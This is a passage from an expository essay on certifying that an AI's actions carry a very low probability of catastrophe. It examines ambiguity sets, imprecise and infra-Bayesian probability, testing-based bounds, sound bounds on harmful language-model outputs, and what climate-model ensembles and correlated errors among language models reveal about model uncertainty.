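For large probabilities and small errors, the KL and chi-square sets nearly agree. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives an approximation of this kind for a family of distances. Applied to the KL set in the table, it gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the exact answer. The approximation is accurate only when the radius is small compared with the probability of harm, and the radius here, 0.01, is ten thousand times that probability.

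The KL set is so pessimistic because KL divergence gives little weight to errors about rare events. For the same reason, lowering the model's probability of catastrophe, p, has little effect on the worst case. If p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the KL worst case falls only from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, while the chi-square worst case falls by a factor of 1,000.

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) calls the usual formula for KL sets "not useful" for rare events. It turns to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α. If the Rényi divergence of the world from the model is at most R, then

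q ≤ (p × e^R)^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 10 and R = 0.01, a modelled probability of one in a million gives a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. As α grows, the bound approaches that of the density-ratio set, but the assumption becomes stronger, because a high order gives heavy weight to any outcome that the model makes much too improbable.

In the Student t example, the standard normal model gave a deviation beyond six a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the true probability was 1.9 × 10⁻³. The true distribution is about 0.19 nats from the model, so a KL set with radius 0.2 contains it. The worst case, meaning the highest probability of such a deviation within the set, is 1.4%, a valid bound about seven times the true value. A chi-square set with the same radius gives a worst case of 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly a hundred times too low, because the true distribution is infinitely far from the model in chi-square distance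 and no finite radius would include it.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) explain this pattern in *What's in a ball?*. Around a normal model, KL sets contain distributions with much heavier tails, but sets based on chi-square and its relatives contain only distributions with tails no heavier than those of a slightly wider normal. Around a lognormal model, which has a heavier tail, a KL set includes distributions with an infinite average, however small its radius. This would make a bound on expected deaths useless, though a bound on the probability of a single yes-or-no harm cannot exceed one.

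Reducing the radius does not remove the problem, because Kruse and colleagues prove that if a heavier-tailed distribution lies at any finite distance from the model, even the smallest ball contains another with the same kind of tail. The distance measure determines which kinds of tail are possible, and the radius limits how much probability the tail can carry. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about extreme losses and shows with Danish fire insurance claims that the bounds depend heavily on the choice of distance.

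### What evidence could fix the radius

Statisticians have a rule for setting a radius from data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets the radius so that, in large samples, the set of distributions within it contains the true one with a chosen confidence. For two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the KL radius is about 1.9/n nats, where n is the number of observations, so a thousand observations give a radius of about 0.0019 nats.

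This covers sampling error, assuming future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. It also fails badly for a harm that nobody has seen, because the rule centres the set on the observed frequencies, and that harm's frequency is zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that a total-variation set can give such an outcome a positive probability, but a KL set cannot. After ten harmless openings of the valve, the worst-case probability of a burst over the KL set would be zero.

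A set centred on a physical model avoids that absurdity, but its radius has to come from another source. On the freezing night, the certifier's model put the probability of a burst at 1.5 in ten million when the true probability was one half. A KL set would have needed a radius of about 7 nats to include the true distribution. The certifier could not have estimated that radius from the mild-weather records, and if it had used 7 nats in all weather, it would never have opened the valve.

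A contamination set has a more natural interpretation, because its ε can be the chance that the safety argument is flawed. The formula then matches the most cautious correction of Ord and colleagues, which assumes that any flaw leads to catastrophe. It also has the same drawback, since certifying a risk of one in a million requires an ε below one in a million. Such a small ε is hard to establish from data, because a one-in-a-million departure from the model will usually not show up in fewer than a million observations.

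The density-ratio set gives the most useful bound, but its assumption is almost the same as its conclusion. If no outcome is more than ten times as likely as the model predicts, then harm is also at most ten times as likely as the model predicts. Engineers could support the factor of ten by testing similar models on minor accidents, as Ord and colleagues recommend, but this helps only if small and large accidents have similar causes.

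A more modest approach checks a model one transition at a time. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how accurately an AI agent represents a transition, such as the chance that an action in one state leads to another, from the agent's choices when given specially designed goals. Even for an agent that pursues those goals perfectly, the error bound is about 1/(2n), where n is the number of steps in the longest goal. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million would need goals half a million steps long. The error is also additive, like a total-variation radius, so it can be larger than a small probability itself.

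Evidence that a model is roughly right, whatever its kind, therefore can't support a bound anywhere near as low as one in a million. Observations can show that a radius (the stated amount of model error) is too small, but for a catastrophe that has never been observed, the claim that the radius is large enough rests mostly on knowledge of the mechanism.

### Replacing one prior with a set

Ambiguity sets can also surround a prior. Robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger helped to develop, repeats a calculation for every prior in a set and reports the range of answers. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability goes further and treats the set as the state of belief. Its basic quantity is the lower prevision, the lowest expected value over the set. A certifier needs the upper probability of harm, which is the highest probability of harm over the set.

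At the chemical plant, the certifier gave corrosion a prior of 10%. Suppose the engineers disagree and will accept any prior up to 50%. After 1,000 clean openings, the upper probability of a burst is about 5 in ten million, still below the limit of one in a million. Any prior up to about 67% would allow the valve to open, so the engineers don't need to agree on a prior to make the decision.

The set must exclude some priors, though. If it includes every prior strictly between zero and one, some prior still makes corrosion almost certain after any number of clean openings, so the upper probability stays at one in a hundred and the certifier learns nothing. If every prior gives frost a probability of zero, then on a freezing night the set is no better than a single prior.

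Similar methods can allow for changes between training and use. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, lay foundations for learning bounds built on credal sets, which are closed and convex sets of probability distributions. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies imprecise probability to agents that learn from their own actions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary theory has to assign a probability to everything.

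*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives bounds for agents whose hypotheses give, for each action, a convex set of possible distributions over what the agent will observe. The actual distribution may be a different member of the set each time, and it may depend on the agent's past behaviour or be chosen by an adversary. In one example, a household robot uses fixed probabilities to predict objects but has only a set of distributions for how people behave.

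A hypothesis is true if the world always stays within its sets, so several hypotheses can be true together. The value of a hypothesis is the reward that the best action guarantees in its worst case. Over T rounds, the regret against a true hypothesis is

T × value − expected total reward.

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the highest value of any true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can grow roughly as √T in two special cases: bandit problems with a certain linear structure, and tasks repeated in episodes with a finite number of states and actions. Their algorithms are not computationally efficient.

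This does address misspecification. At the plant, one hypothesis could be that the valve bursts at most once in ten million openings in mild weather, and that anything can happen in frost. This hypothesis is true even though it doesn't explain how cold makes steel brittle, and in its worst case, a valve opened on a freezing night is certain to burst. But the theorem gives a guarantee for a hypothesis only if the truth fits the stated part completely and so never leaves the sets. The designers can widen the sets to allow for some error, but they then have to choose a radius again, and wider sets usually have a lower guaranteed value.

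The guarantee also concerns total reward, which is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose a harmless round earns one point and a harmful round earns none. Over a million rounds, a regret of √T, ignoring constants, allows a thousand harmful rounds. A catastrophe that ends the experiment is worse still, because it leaves the agent no later rounds in which to use what it has learned.

Low regret can require the agent to take risks. Suppose that opening the valve earns a reward, and that under a second hypothesis the valve is safe in all weather. The records from mild weather fit both hypotheses. To have low regret against the second, an agent must open the valve in frost often enough to find out whether that hypothesis is true. A certifier should instead take the worst case over both hypotheses, which keeps the valve shut in frost, so the agent never learns whether opening it then is safe.

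Suppose one distribution in such a set gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. Conditioning each separately would discard the evidence that favours the first. The infra-Bayesian update rule keeps these probabilities as weights and adds to each distribution an offset, the value the agent expected if the observation turned out differently. With the weights and offsets, the plan that looked best before the observation still looks best after it.

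Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first reinforcement-learning agent to use this rule (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. The problems had a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so the experiment shows that the method can run, but not that it can handle anything like the open world.

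### Counting harmless trials

Some bounds use no world model. If harm has probability q on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n trials without harm, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm per trial is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". A bound of one in a million needs about three million harmless trials.

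As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this long without a failure would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, since that claim would require a prior.

For the valve, 1,000 clean openings give a bound of 0.3%, while the Bayesian certifier reported 1.5 in ten million. The 20,000-fold difference comes from the certifier's two theories and their priors, not from the record. The 0.3% bound holds in mild weather whatever the pipe is made of, but neither it nor the Bayesian figure applies in frost.

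A different calculation needs fewer trials. Whatever the failure rate, the chance that a system passes n independent trials and then fails the next is at most about 0.37/n, so 370,000 trials keep this combined chance below one in a million. But the combined chance is small partly because an unsafe system may fail testing and never be used, so it doesn't show that a system that has passed is safe. If every candidate has the same dangerous failure rate, those that pass are as dangerous as those that fail.

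The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. If they come in batches of 100 and every trial in a batch has the same outcome, three million trials provide only as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to one in 10,000. Nobody can run millions of trials of an action that might cause a global catastrophe. Developers can simulate the action instead, but then the bound depends on a world model.

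### Conservative priors

Specialists in software reliability, including Peter Bishop and Lorenzo Strigini, developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they can justify, for example 80% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and finds the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the test results, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

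This can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose an engineer can justify 99% confidence that the valve's burst rate is at most one in ten million. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 1% on a burst rate just low enough that the valve would have a good chance of passing the tests. After 1,000 clean openings, the worst-case probability of a burst at the next opening is about 3.8 in a million, so the valve stays shut. The probability falls below one in a million after about 4,100 clean openings, compared with the three million required under the rule of three.

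Most of that reduction comes from the engineer's confidence. If the engineer were 90% confident instead of 99%, the valve would need about 44,000 clean openings. This dependence is visible because the assessor has to state the belief and defend it. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), evidence for the belief can include experience with similar earlier systems. A new kind of AI action has few similar precedents.

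Later work relaxes some of the assumptions about testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows one failure to change the chance of another. Bishop and colleagues proposed "confidence bootstrapping" for autonomous vehicles, in which a small initial deployment supplies the evidence for a larger one. This approach suits harms that a company can survive and learn from, but when the possible catastrophe is irreversible, even the first deployment needs a certificate.

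### Conformal methods and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, a method from machine learning, replaces independence with a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the cases are equally probable in any order. Suppose sensors measure the strain on the pipe at each of n openings. If the next opening is exchangeable with these, its strain exceeds the highest on record with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution of strain, but lowering the bound to one in a million requires 999,999 earlier openings.

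The probability is an average over the possible records and the next case, so it may not hold on a particular night. A freezing night after a thousand mild ones breaks exchangeability, as does an agent that chooses actions because they pass the test. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining separate probabilistic guarantees for an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. The open problems it lists include estimating such bounds from dependent records and maintaining them as conditions drift during deployment.

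### Sound bounds for language models

Anyone with access to a language model can compute the exact probability of any given answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that one model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, with fixed settings and a maximum answer length. A separate classifier or a human decides which answers are harmful. The experiments use a short list of forbidden words for this.

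A new method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at each word or part of a word. It searches the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so it is a lower bound with no statistical error. This bound can refute a claim of safety but can't establish one, because the search may miss some harmful answers.

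Nazeri and colleagues compute the upper bound with a standard statistical interval based on random samples. With about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, Microsoft's Phi-4 produced no harmful answers in the samples, and the upper bound on its probability of harm was about 25% to 28%. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on a different prompt, the upper bound was about 4% to 5%. But the search found harmful answers from both models, with lower bounds of up to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama.

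More samples would lower the upper bounds, but only in inverse proportion to the number of samples, by the rule of three. The tree search could also give a sound upper bound, equal to one minus the total probability of all the complete harmless answers it found. To certify a bound of one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers that together hold all but a millionth of the probability, which is spread over an enormous number of possible answers. That bound would apply only to a single prompt and to harm as the classifier defines it, and would not cover what people do with the answer.

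## What the spread of an ensemble of climate models measures

A certifier that takes a worst case around its world model needs an estimate of how far that model could be from the truth. One way to get one is to build several models and see how much they disagree, as climate scientists have done since the 1990s. They use the term "ensemble" for a collection of models, or of model runs, used to address the same question, and "ensemble spread" for the range or variance of the results. The spread measures how much the models differ from one another, which can understate how far they are from the truth because they may all be wrong in the same direction.

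### What each kind of ensemble varies

In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019), Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues sort the uncertainty about future climate into three categories. The first is future emissions. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so climate scientists choose an emissions scenario and make projections that hold only if it comes true. The second is internal variability. The climate is chaotic, so even a perfect model could not predict which years of the 2090s will be warm or cold. The third is the models themselves, which may omit processes, use the wrong equations or have the wrong parameters. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton estimated in 2009 that internal variability and model differences cause most of the uncertainty in temperature forecasts for the next decade or two, and that the choice of scenario matters most by the end of the century.

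Different ensembles sample different parts of this uncertainty. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al.) describes the main types of ensemble.

| Ensemble | What varies | What it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | The starting state of one model | Internal variability |
| Perturbed-parameter | Uncertain numbers inside one model | Parameter uncertainty, within one structure |
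| Multi-model | Whole models from different institutions | Part of the structural uncertainty, mixed with the rest |

Modellers represent clouds with formulas containing numbers that nobody can measure directly. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues published the first results of climateprediction.net, which varied six such numbers in a model from Britain's Met Office and ran more than 2,000 simulations on volunteers' computers. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from below 2 °C to above 11 °C across versions of the model that simulated the present climate about as realistically as other leading models did. The range across the models in CMIP3, the third phase of the international model comparison project, was only 2.1 to 4.4 °C.

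The width of such a range depends heavily on what the experimenters vary. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) reports sensitivities of about 2 to 5 °C for another ensemble of the same Met Office model, with parameter values chosen differently. It also reports about 4 to 10 °C for versions of a Japanese model and about 2 to 3 °C for versions of an American one. The last two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them excludes the true value. Even a wide range produced by varying one model's parameters can therefore miss the true value.

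### An ensemble of opportunity

A multi-model ensemble at least varies the structure. CMIP now includes more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions. The models come from whichever institutions had the money and interest to take part, not from a random sample of a defined population, so climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity". *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) points out that most groups contribute only their best model. The ensemble is therefore a collection of best guesses and may contain no model built to find out how bad climate change could get.

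Knutti and colleagues give an example of how the spread can mislead. In CMIP3, the range of warming by 2100 looked wider for two lower-emission scenarios than for the highest one, although uncertainty should grow with the amount of warming. This happened because fewer models had run the highest scenario. When the researchers kept only the models that had run all the scenarios, the ranges for the two lower scenarios shrank considerably.

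The models are also related. Kuma and colleagues traced the code of 167 models and found 12 main families, as Stanley (2023) reports in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*. Brands reports in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation* that models with similar atmospheric components tend to make similar errors in regional air circulation. Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth begin *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* with Wittgenstein's image of someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

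### Truth at the centre, or truth as one more member

Getting a probability from an ensemble requires an assumption about how the models relate to the truth. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, distinguish two such assumptions. Under the truth-centred assumption, each model is the truth plus an independent error, so the errors cancel when the models are averaged. Under the "statistically indistinguishable" assumption, the truth and the models all come from the same distribution, so the truth is like one more member of the ensemble.

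The two readings give very different ranges for climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) calculate in *On the meaning of independence in climate science* that, under the truth-centred reading, the 19 sensitivity values available for CMIP3 would give a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. Adding models would narrow the interval further, so modellers could determine the climate's future as precisely as they liked without learning anything new about clouds. If the truth is instead like one more member of the ensemble, the range of plausible answers stays about as wide as the ensemble, and adding models only shows the shape of the distribution more clearly.

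One can test these readings by averaging models of the present climate and comparing the average with observations. Suppose each of M models has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If the models' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the error of the average falls towards zero as M grows. Otherwise it never falls below σ√ρ. Knutti and colleagues found that for surface temperature, about half of the typical error would remain even after averaging infinitely many models of the same quality. The error shrank little beyond about five models and almost not at all beyond ten. The largest errors shrank least, which suggests that many models misrepresent the same processes.

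This rules out the truth-centred reading. *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a post on Annan and Hargreaves's blog, calls it "theoretically implausible and observationally refuted". The other reading, that the truth is one more draw from the distribution, fits better but not perfectly. Under that reading, every model's error contains the same random difference between the truth and the distribution's mean, so ρ should be 0.5 and about 71% of the typical error should survive averaging. The measured share is about half, which suggests that, for present-day temperature, the truth is somewhat closer to the middle of the distribution than a typical model is.

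A rank histogram more directly tests the second reading, that the truth is like another member of the ensemble. At each place on the map, the models' values are ranked from lowest to highest, and the histogram counts where the observed value falls among them. If the truth is like another member, every rank should be equally common. Observations cluster at the ends if the ensemble is too narrow and in the middle if it is too wide. Yokohata and colleagues applied this test to two multi-model ensembles and four perturbed-parameter ones. The multi-model ensembles passed on the global scale, though they tended to be too wide. Some of the perturbed-parameter ensembles were too narrow for variables such as sea-level air pressure.

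These results are encouraging, but they concern the present climate, which modellers can see while they adjust their models. Knutti and colleagues found that how well a model simulates the present is only weakly related to how much warming it predicts.

### The effective number of models

Some researchers have tried to save the truth-centred approach by counting related models as fewer than they appear. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 CMIP3 models across 35 climate quantities. They first removed the error pattern common to all the models, then measured how similar the remaining errors were. One of their methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the models:

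effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Pennell and Reichler estimated the effective number of independent models in an ensemble of 24. This number is 24 if the models' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. After removing the error pattern common to the models, they got about 7.5 with one method and about 9 with another. When they kept the common pattern, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four. They also estimated that one more model would add 1 to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with 4.2% if it were independent.

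Annan and Hargreaves object that even a small effective number of independent models can justify absurd confidence. If eight models had independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight missed on the same side would be 1 in 128. The models' full range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would then contain the true sensitivity with more than 99% probability. Nobody who knows the models' shared limitations would believe that. If the truth is instead treated as another draw from the same distribution as the models, it falls outside the range of the eight with a probability of 2 in 9.

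They propose a different definition, under which two models are independent for a given researcher if learning one model's output would not improve the researcher's prediction of the other's, beyond what the ensemble as a whole already reveals. Models from the same institution do not meet this definition. Given one model's output and the unlabelled outputs of 24 models that included its sibling, a simple rule assigned the sibling a probability of about 9%, compared with 4% for a blind guess. But correcting for such relationships makes little difference to the average. If near-copies of eight models joined an ensemble of 15, its effective size would fall only from 15 to 14.6.

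This definition is clearer, but it deliberately makes no reference to the real world. Twenty models could be independent in this sense and still all omit the same process. The effective number of models therefore does not measure the size of their shared error.

### How the IPCC widened the range

In its Fifth Assessment Report, in 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that under a high-emission scenario the last two decades of this century would be 2.6 to 4.8 °C warmer than 1986–2005. This was the 5–95% range of the CMIP5 models. Taken at face value, the range should contain the actual warming with 90% probability, which the IPCC calls "very likely". The IPCC called it only "likely", which means at least 66%, to allow for errors that all the models might share.

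This is a large correction. If "likely" means exactly 66% and the distribution is normal, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.7 and the 90% range becomes 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The lower probability came from expert judgement rather than a formula, and that judgement seems reasonable for a range of temperatures.

For a rare catastrophe, the same correction is far too sensitive to the number the experts choose. Suppose harm occurs when some quantity exceeds a limit, and the spread of the models gives this a probability of one in a million. Widening the normal distribution by the same factor raises the probability to about 1 in 340. If the experts had assigned the models' 90% range a probability of 80% instead of 66%, the result would be about 1 in 9,400. Few people could justify choosing one of these percentages over the other, yet the resulting risks differ by a factor of nearly 30. The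 result also depends on assuming a normal distribution, and a heavier tail would change it.

### Probability, lower bound or list of possibilities

Philosophers disagree about what kind of information the spread contains. The most ambitious view is that it gives probabilities. Eric Winsberg objects that we have no good reason to expect models to be normally distributed around the truth, and gives a larger role to expert judgement. Corey Dethier defends the use of statistics. On this view, an ensemble does not have to be a random sample, because statisticians often work with non-random samples, provided they have a statistical model that describes well enough how the data relate to the quantity of interest. This is a good answer to the complaint about sampling, but someone then has to justify the statistical model. The rank histograms provide some justification for ordinary values in the present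 climate and almost none for extreme values in a future one.

Wendy Parker examined whether agreement among models should raise confidence in what they agree on. It should if the ensemble probably contains a model accurate enough for the question, or if the models would be unlikely to agree on a false answer. Parker concluded in 2011 that nobody had shown that either condition held for the climate models of the time. What the models agree on may still be true, but the evidence for it then comes from elsewhere, such as basic physics.

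Stainforth and colleagues make the more modest claim that the spread is a lower bound on the range of uncertainty. Scientists cannot dismiss an outcome that a credible model produces, and further models may produce worse outcomes. The history of climateprediction.net fits this view, but the bound is not strict, because other evidence can count against an outcome. In 2013 the IPCC judged a climate sensitivity above 6 °C very unlikely, although some versions of the Met Office model had produced sensitivities above 11 °C.

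Gregor Betz would treat model results as possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and he doubts that every result is even a real possibility. Every climate model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, so a simulated outcome may be impossible on Earth. To establish that an outcome is possible, scientists have to check that it is consistent with everything else that is known.

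Under the more modest views, a certifier can use world models to block an action but not to approve one. If a credible model predicts a catastrophe, the certifier has a reason to block the action until someone shows why the prediction can be discounted. The lack of such a prediction isn't enough to approve the action, because the models may not cover every possibility. Only the probability view would let the certifier approve an action because its models agree, and that view depends on assumptions that nobody can test for events this rare.

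### Small errors in the equations

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith make a broader criticism in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). They use "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world in which a model's simulations are perfect. Probabilities calculated from a model are valid in model-land, and Thompson and Smith see two ways to get from these to probabilities for the real world. One is to compare many forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do every day. The other is to use expert judgement about how the model falls short, as the IPCC did for its temperature range. Forecasts of the climate in 2100 can't yet be compared with what happened, so they depend on expert judgement, as does a certificate for an unprecedented action.

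Thompson and Smith also warn of the "hawkmoth effect". In the better-known butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting state of a chaotic system can grow until it ruins a forecast. In the hawkmoth effect, a tiny error in the equations can ruin the forecast even if the starting state is measured perfectly. For example, let x be the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction of the most it could hold, and suppose next year's value is r × x × (1 − x). If r is 3.82, the population fluctuates irregularly. If r is 3.83, it settles into a cycle of three values. An error of about a quarter of one per cent in r therefore changes both next decade's forecast and the long-run pattern.

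Roman Frigg, Smith and colleagues had already made the hawkmoth argument in 2014. Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that simple examples of this kind do not show that climate projections have the same problem. Small changes in a system's equations can alter its behavior greatly or hardly at all, and mathematics alone cannot establish which is true of the climate. Climate projections also concern averages over decades rather than the weather on a given day, and many averages are much less sensitive than individual paths.

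Their answer seems right about global temperature, which depends largely on how much energy the Earth receives and loses. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan similarly consider the projected warming of around 2 to 4 °C over the century credible, along with the prediction that land will warm about 50% more than the oceans, but they find little evidence that predictions of fine local detail can be trusted. The hawkmoth effect therefore does not ruin every forecast, but it does mean that a small error in a model does not guarantee a small error in its predictions. A certifier would have to show separately that the probability of harm is insensitive to such errors, which is much easier for a pipe than for a society.

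### Several learned world models

An AI certifier could make ensembles of all these types. It could run one learned world model many times with different random numbers, which would sample chance within that model. It could train the same architecture several times with different settings, which resembles a perturbed-parameter ensemble. It could also use models from different developers. In each case, its confidence would depend on how often the models make the same mistake. Nobody has measured this for world models that predict catastrophes, but several researchers have measured it for language models that answer questions.

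*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

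A vote among such models adds little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. For judging harm, this favours following the credible model that gives the highest probability of harm instead of the majority, but doing so also blocks more harmless actions. It would also not have helped on the other 1.6% of questions, where no model was right.

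Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated an effective number for a panel of nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ at 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The effective number of judges was also close to two on a different task, comparing pairs of answers.

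Pairwise correlations can also miss the failures that matter most to a certifier, in which every model is wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, but all three models could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. It is a quarter of the time if the number of wrong models is always one or three, and never if that number is always zero or two.

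In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found such an excess in practice. All 67 language models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The exact size of the excess is doubtful, because the 5.2% is only 17 problems and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. But pairwise correlations can still underestimate how often all the models fail together, and a certifier that measured only those correlations would have the same weakness.

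Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. Individual error rates mattered about as much as correlation.

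The correlation matters far more when errors are rare, as it does for two safety arguments that share a flaw. If two world models each wrongly approve one dangerous action in a thousand, a correlation of 0.26 means that both approve about one in 3,800, instead of the one in a million expected if their errors were independent. The correlation for rare errors could differ from the one Gorbett and colleagues measured, but the joint error rate would stay near one in a million only if the correlation were close to zero, and a certifier would need millions of dangerous test cases to show that it was.

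Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models label both claims true, they have certainly made an error together. The check misses cases in which both models consistently label the false claim true and the true one false. Ten networks trained on the chemical plant's records from mild weather could make this kind of error, all labeling "the valve is safe to open in frost" true and "the valve is dangerous to open in frost" false.

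Climate modellers have a partial defence, because some of the agreement among their models comes from shared, well-tested physics and not from shared flaws. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree where observations settle how a process works and differ where observations do not. This is also a good rule for choosing a certifier's world models. At the plant, ten models that agree about mild days but differ widely about freezing nights would be much more useful than ten that agree about both, because the disagreement would give the operators a reason to keep the valve shut until someone had tested the steel in the cold.

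## Giving models equal or unequal weight

A certificate needs a single number, even when its models give very different results. Climate scientists face the same problem when governments ask how warm the century will be. For years they mostly gave every model the same weight and took the average, a practice called model democracy, or "one model, one vote". They could also weight the models unequally, leave some out, or act on the worst result that is still plausible. The choice usually changes the estimate of global temperature by less than a degree, but it can change the estimate of a small probability of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

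### One model, one vote

Giving models equal weight reproduces the present climate well. Katzenberger and colleagues cite many studies in which the average of several models matched observations better than the individual models, because some of their errors cancel. Averaging also reduces the risk of relying on a chance result. In one study they describe, samples of only two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although eruptions cool the climate.

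Equal weights also mean that researchers don't have to decide which model is best. The ranking depends on the variable and the measure of error, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could probably find a measure to support it. A badly chosen measure can make a weighted average worse than an unweighted one.

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, argues against giving climate models equal weight, using the example of a garden party. The host wants to know whether to put up a tent, and consults the newspaper forecast, the farmer next door and the sky. Few hosts would give the three equal weight, because they know from experience which to trust. A second newspaper would add little, since all the papers rely on the same few weather models. Similarly, a climate model's weight should depend on its skill and on how much information it adds to the others.

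Knutti was still wary of the alternatives. Modellers adjust their models to some of the observations later used to score them, so a good score can mislead. For example, a model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide can reproduce past warming if it also exaggerates the cooling from aerosols, airborne particles that mostly reflect sunlight. It will then warm too much once the aerosols decline.

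Knutti thought scientists would find it easier to agree on dropping a few models that violate basic physics than on which model is best. He also warned that giving less weight to extreme models and more to models that agree with each other leads to overconfidence. He thought that an extreme model would probably teach scientists more, even by failing, than another model in the middle of the range.

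### The hot models

Giving every model equal weight became hard to defend when the CMIP6 results arrived. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 27% of the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in CMIP5, and that 18% had a sensitivity above 5 °C. These "hot models" tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and the ones that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. A 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues had combined evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and physical processes, and found a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 2.2 to 4.9 °C.

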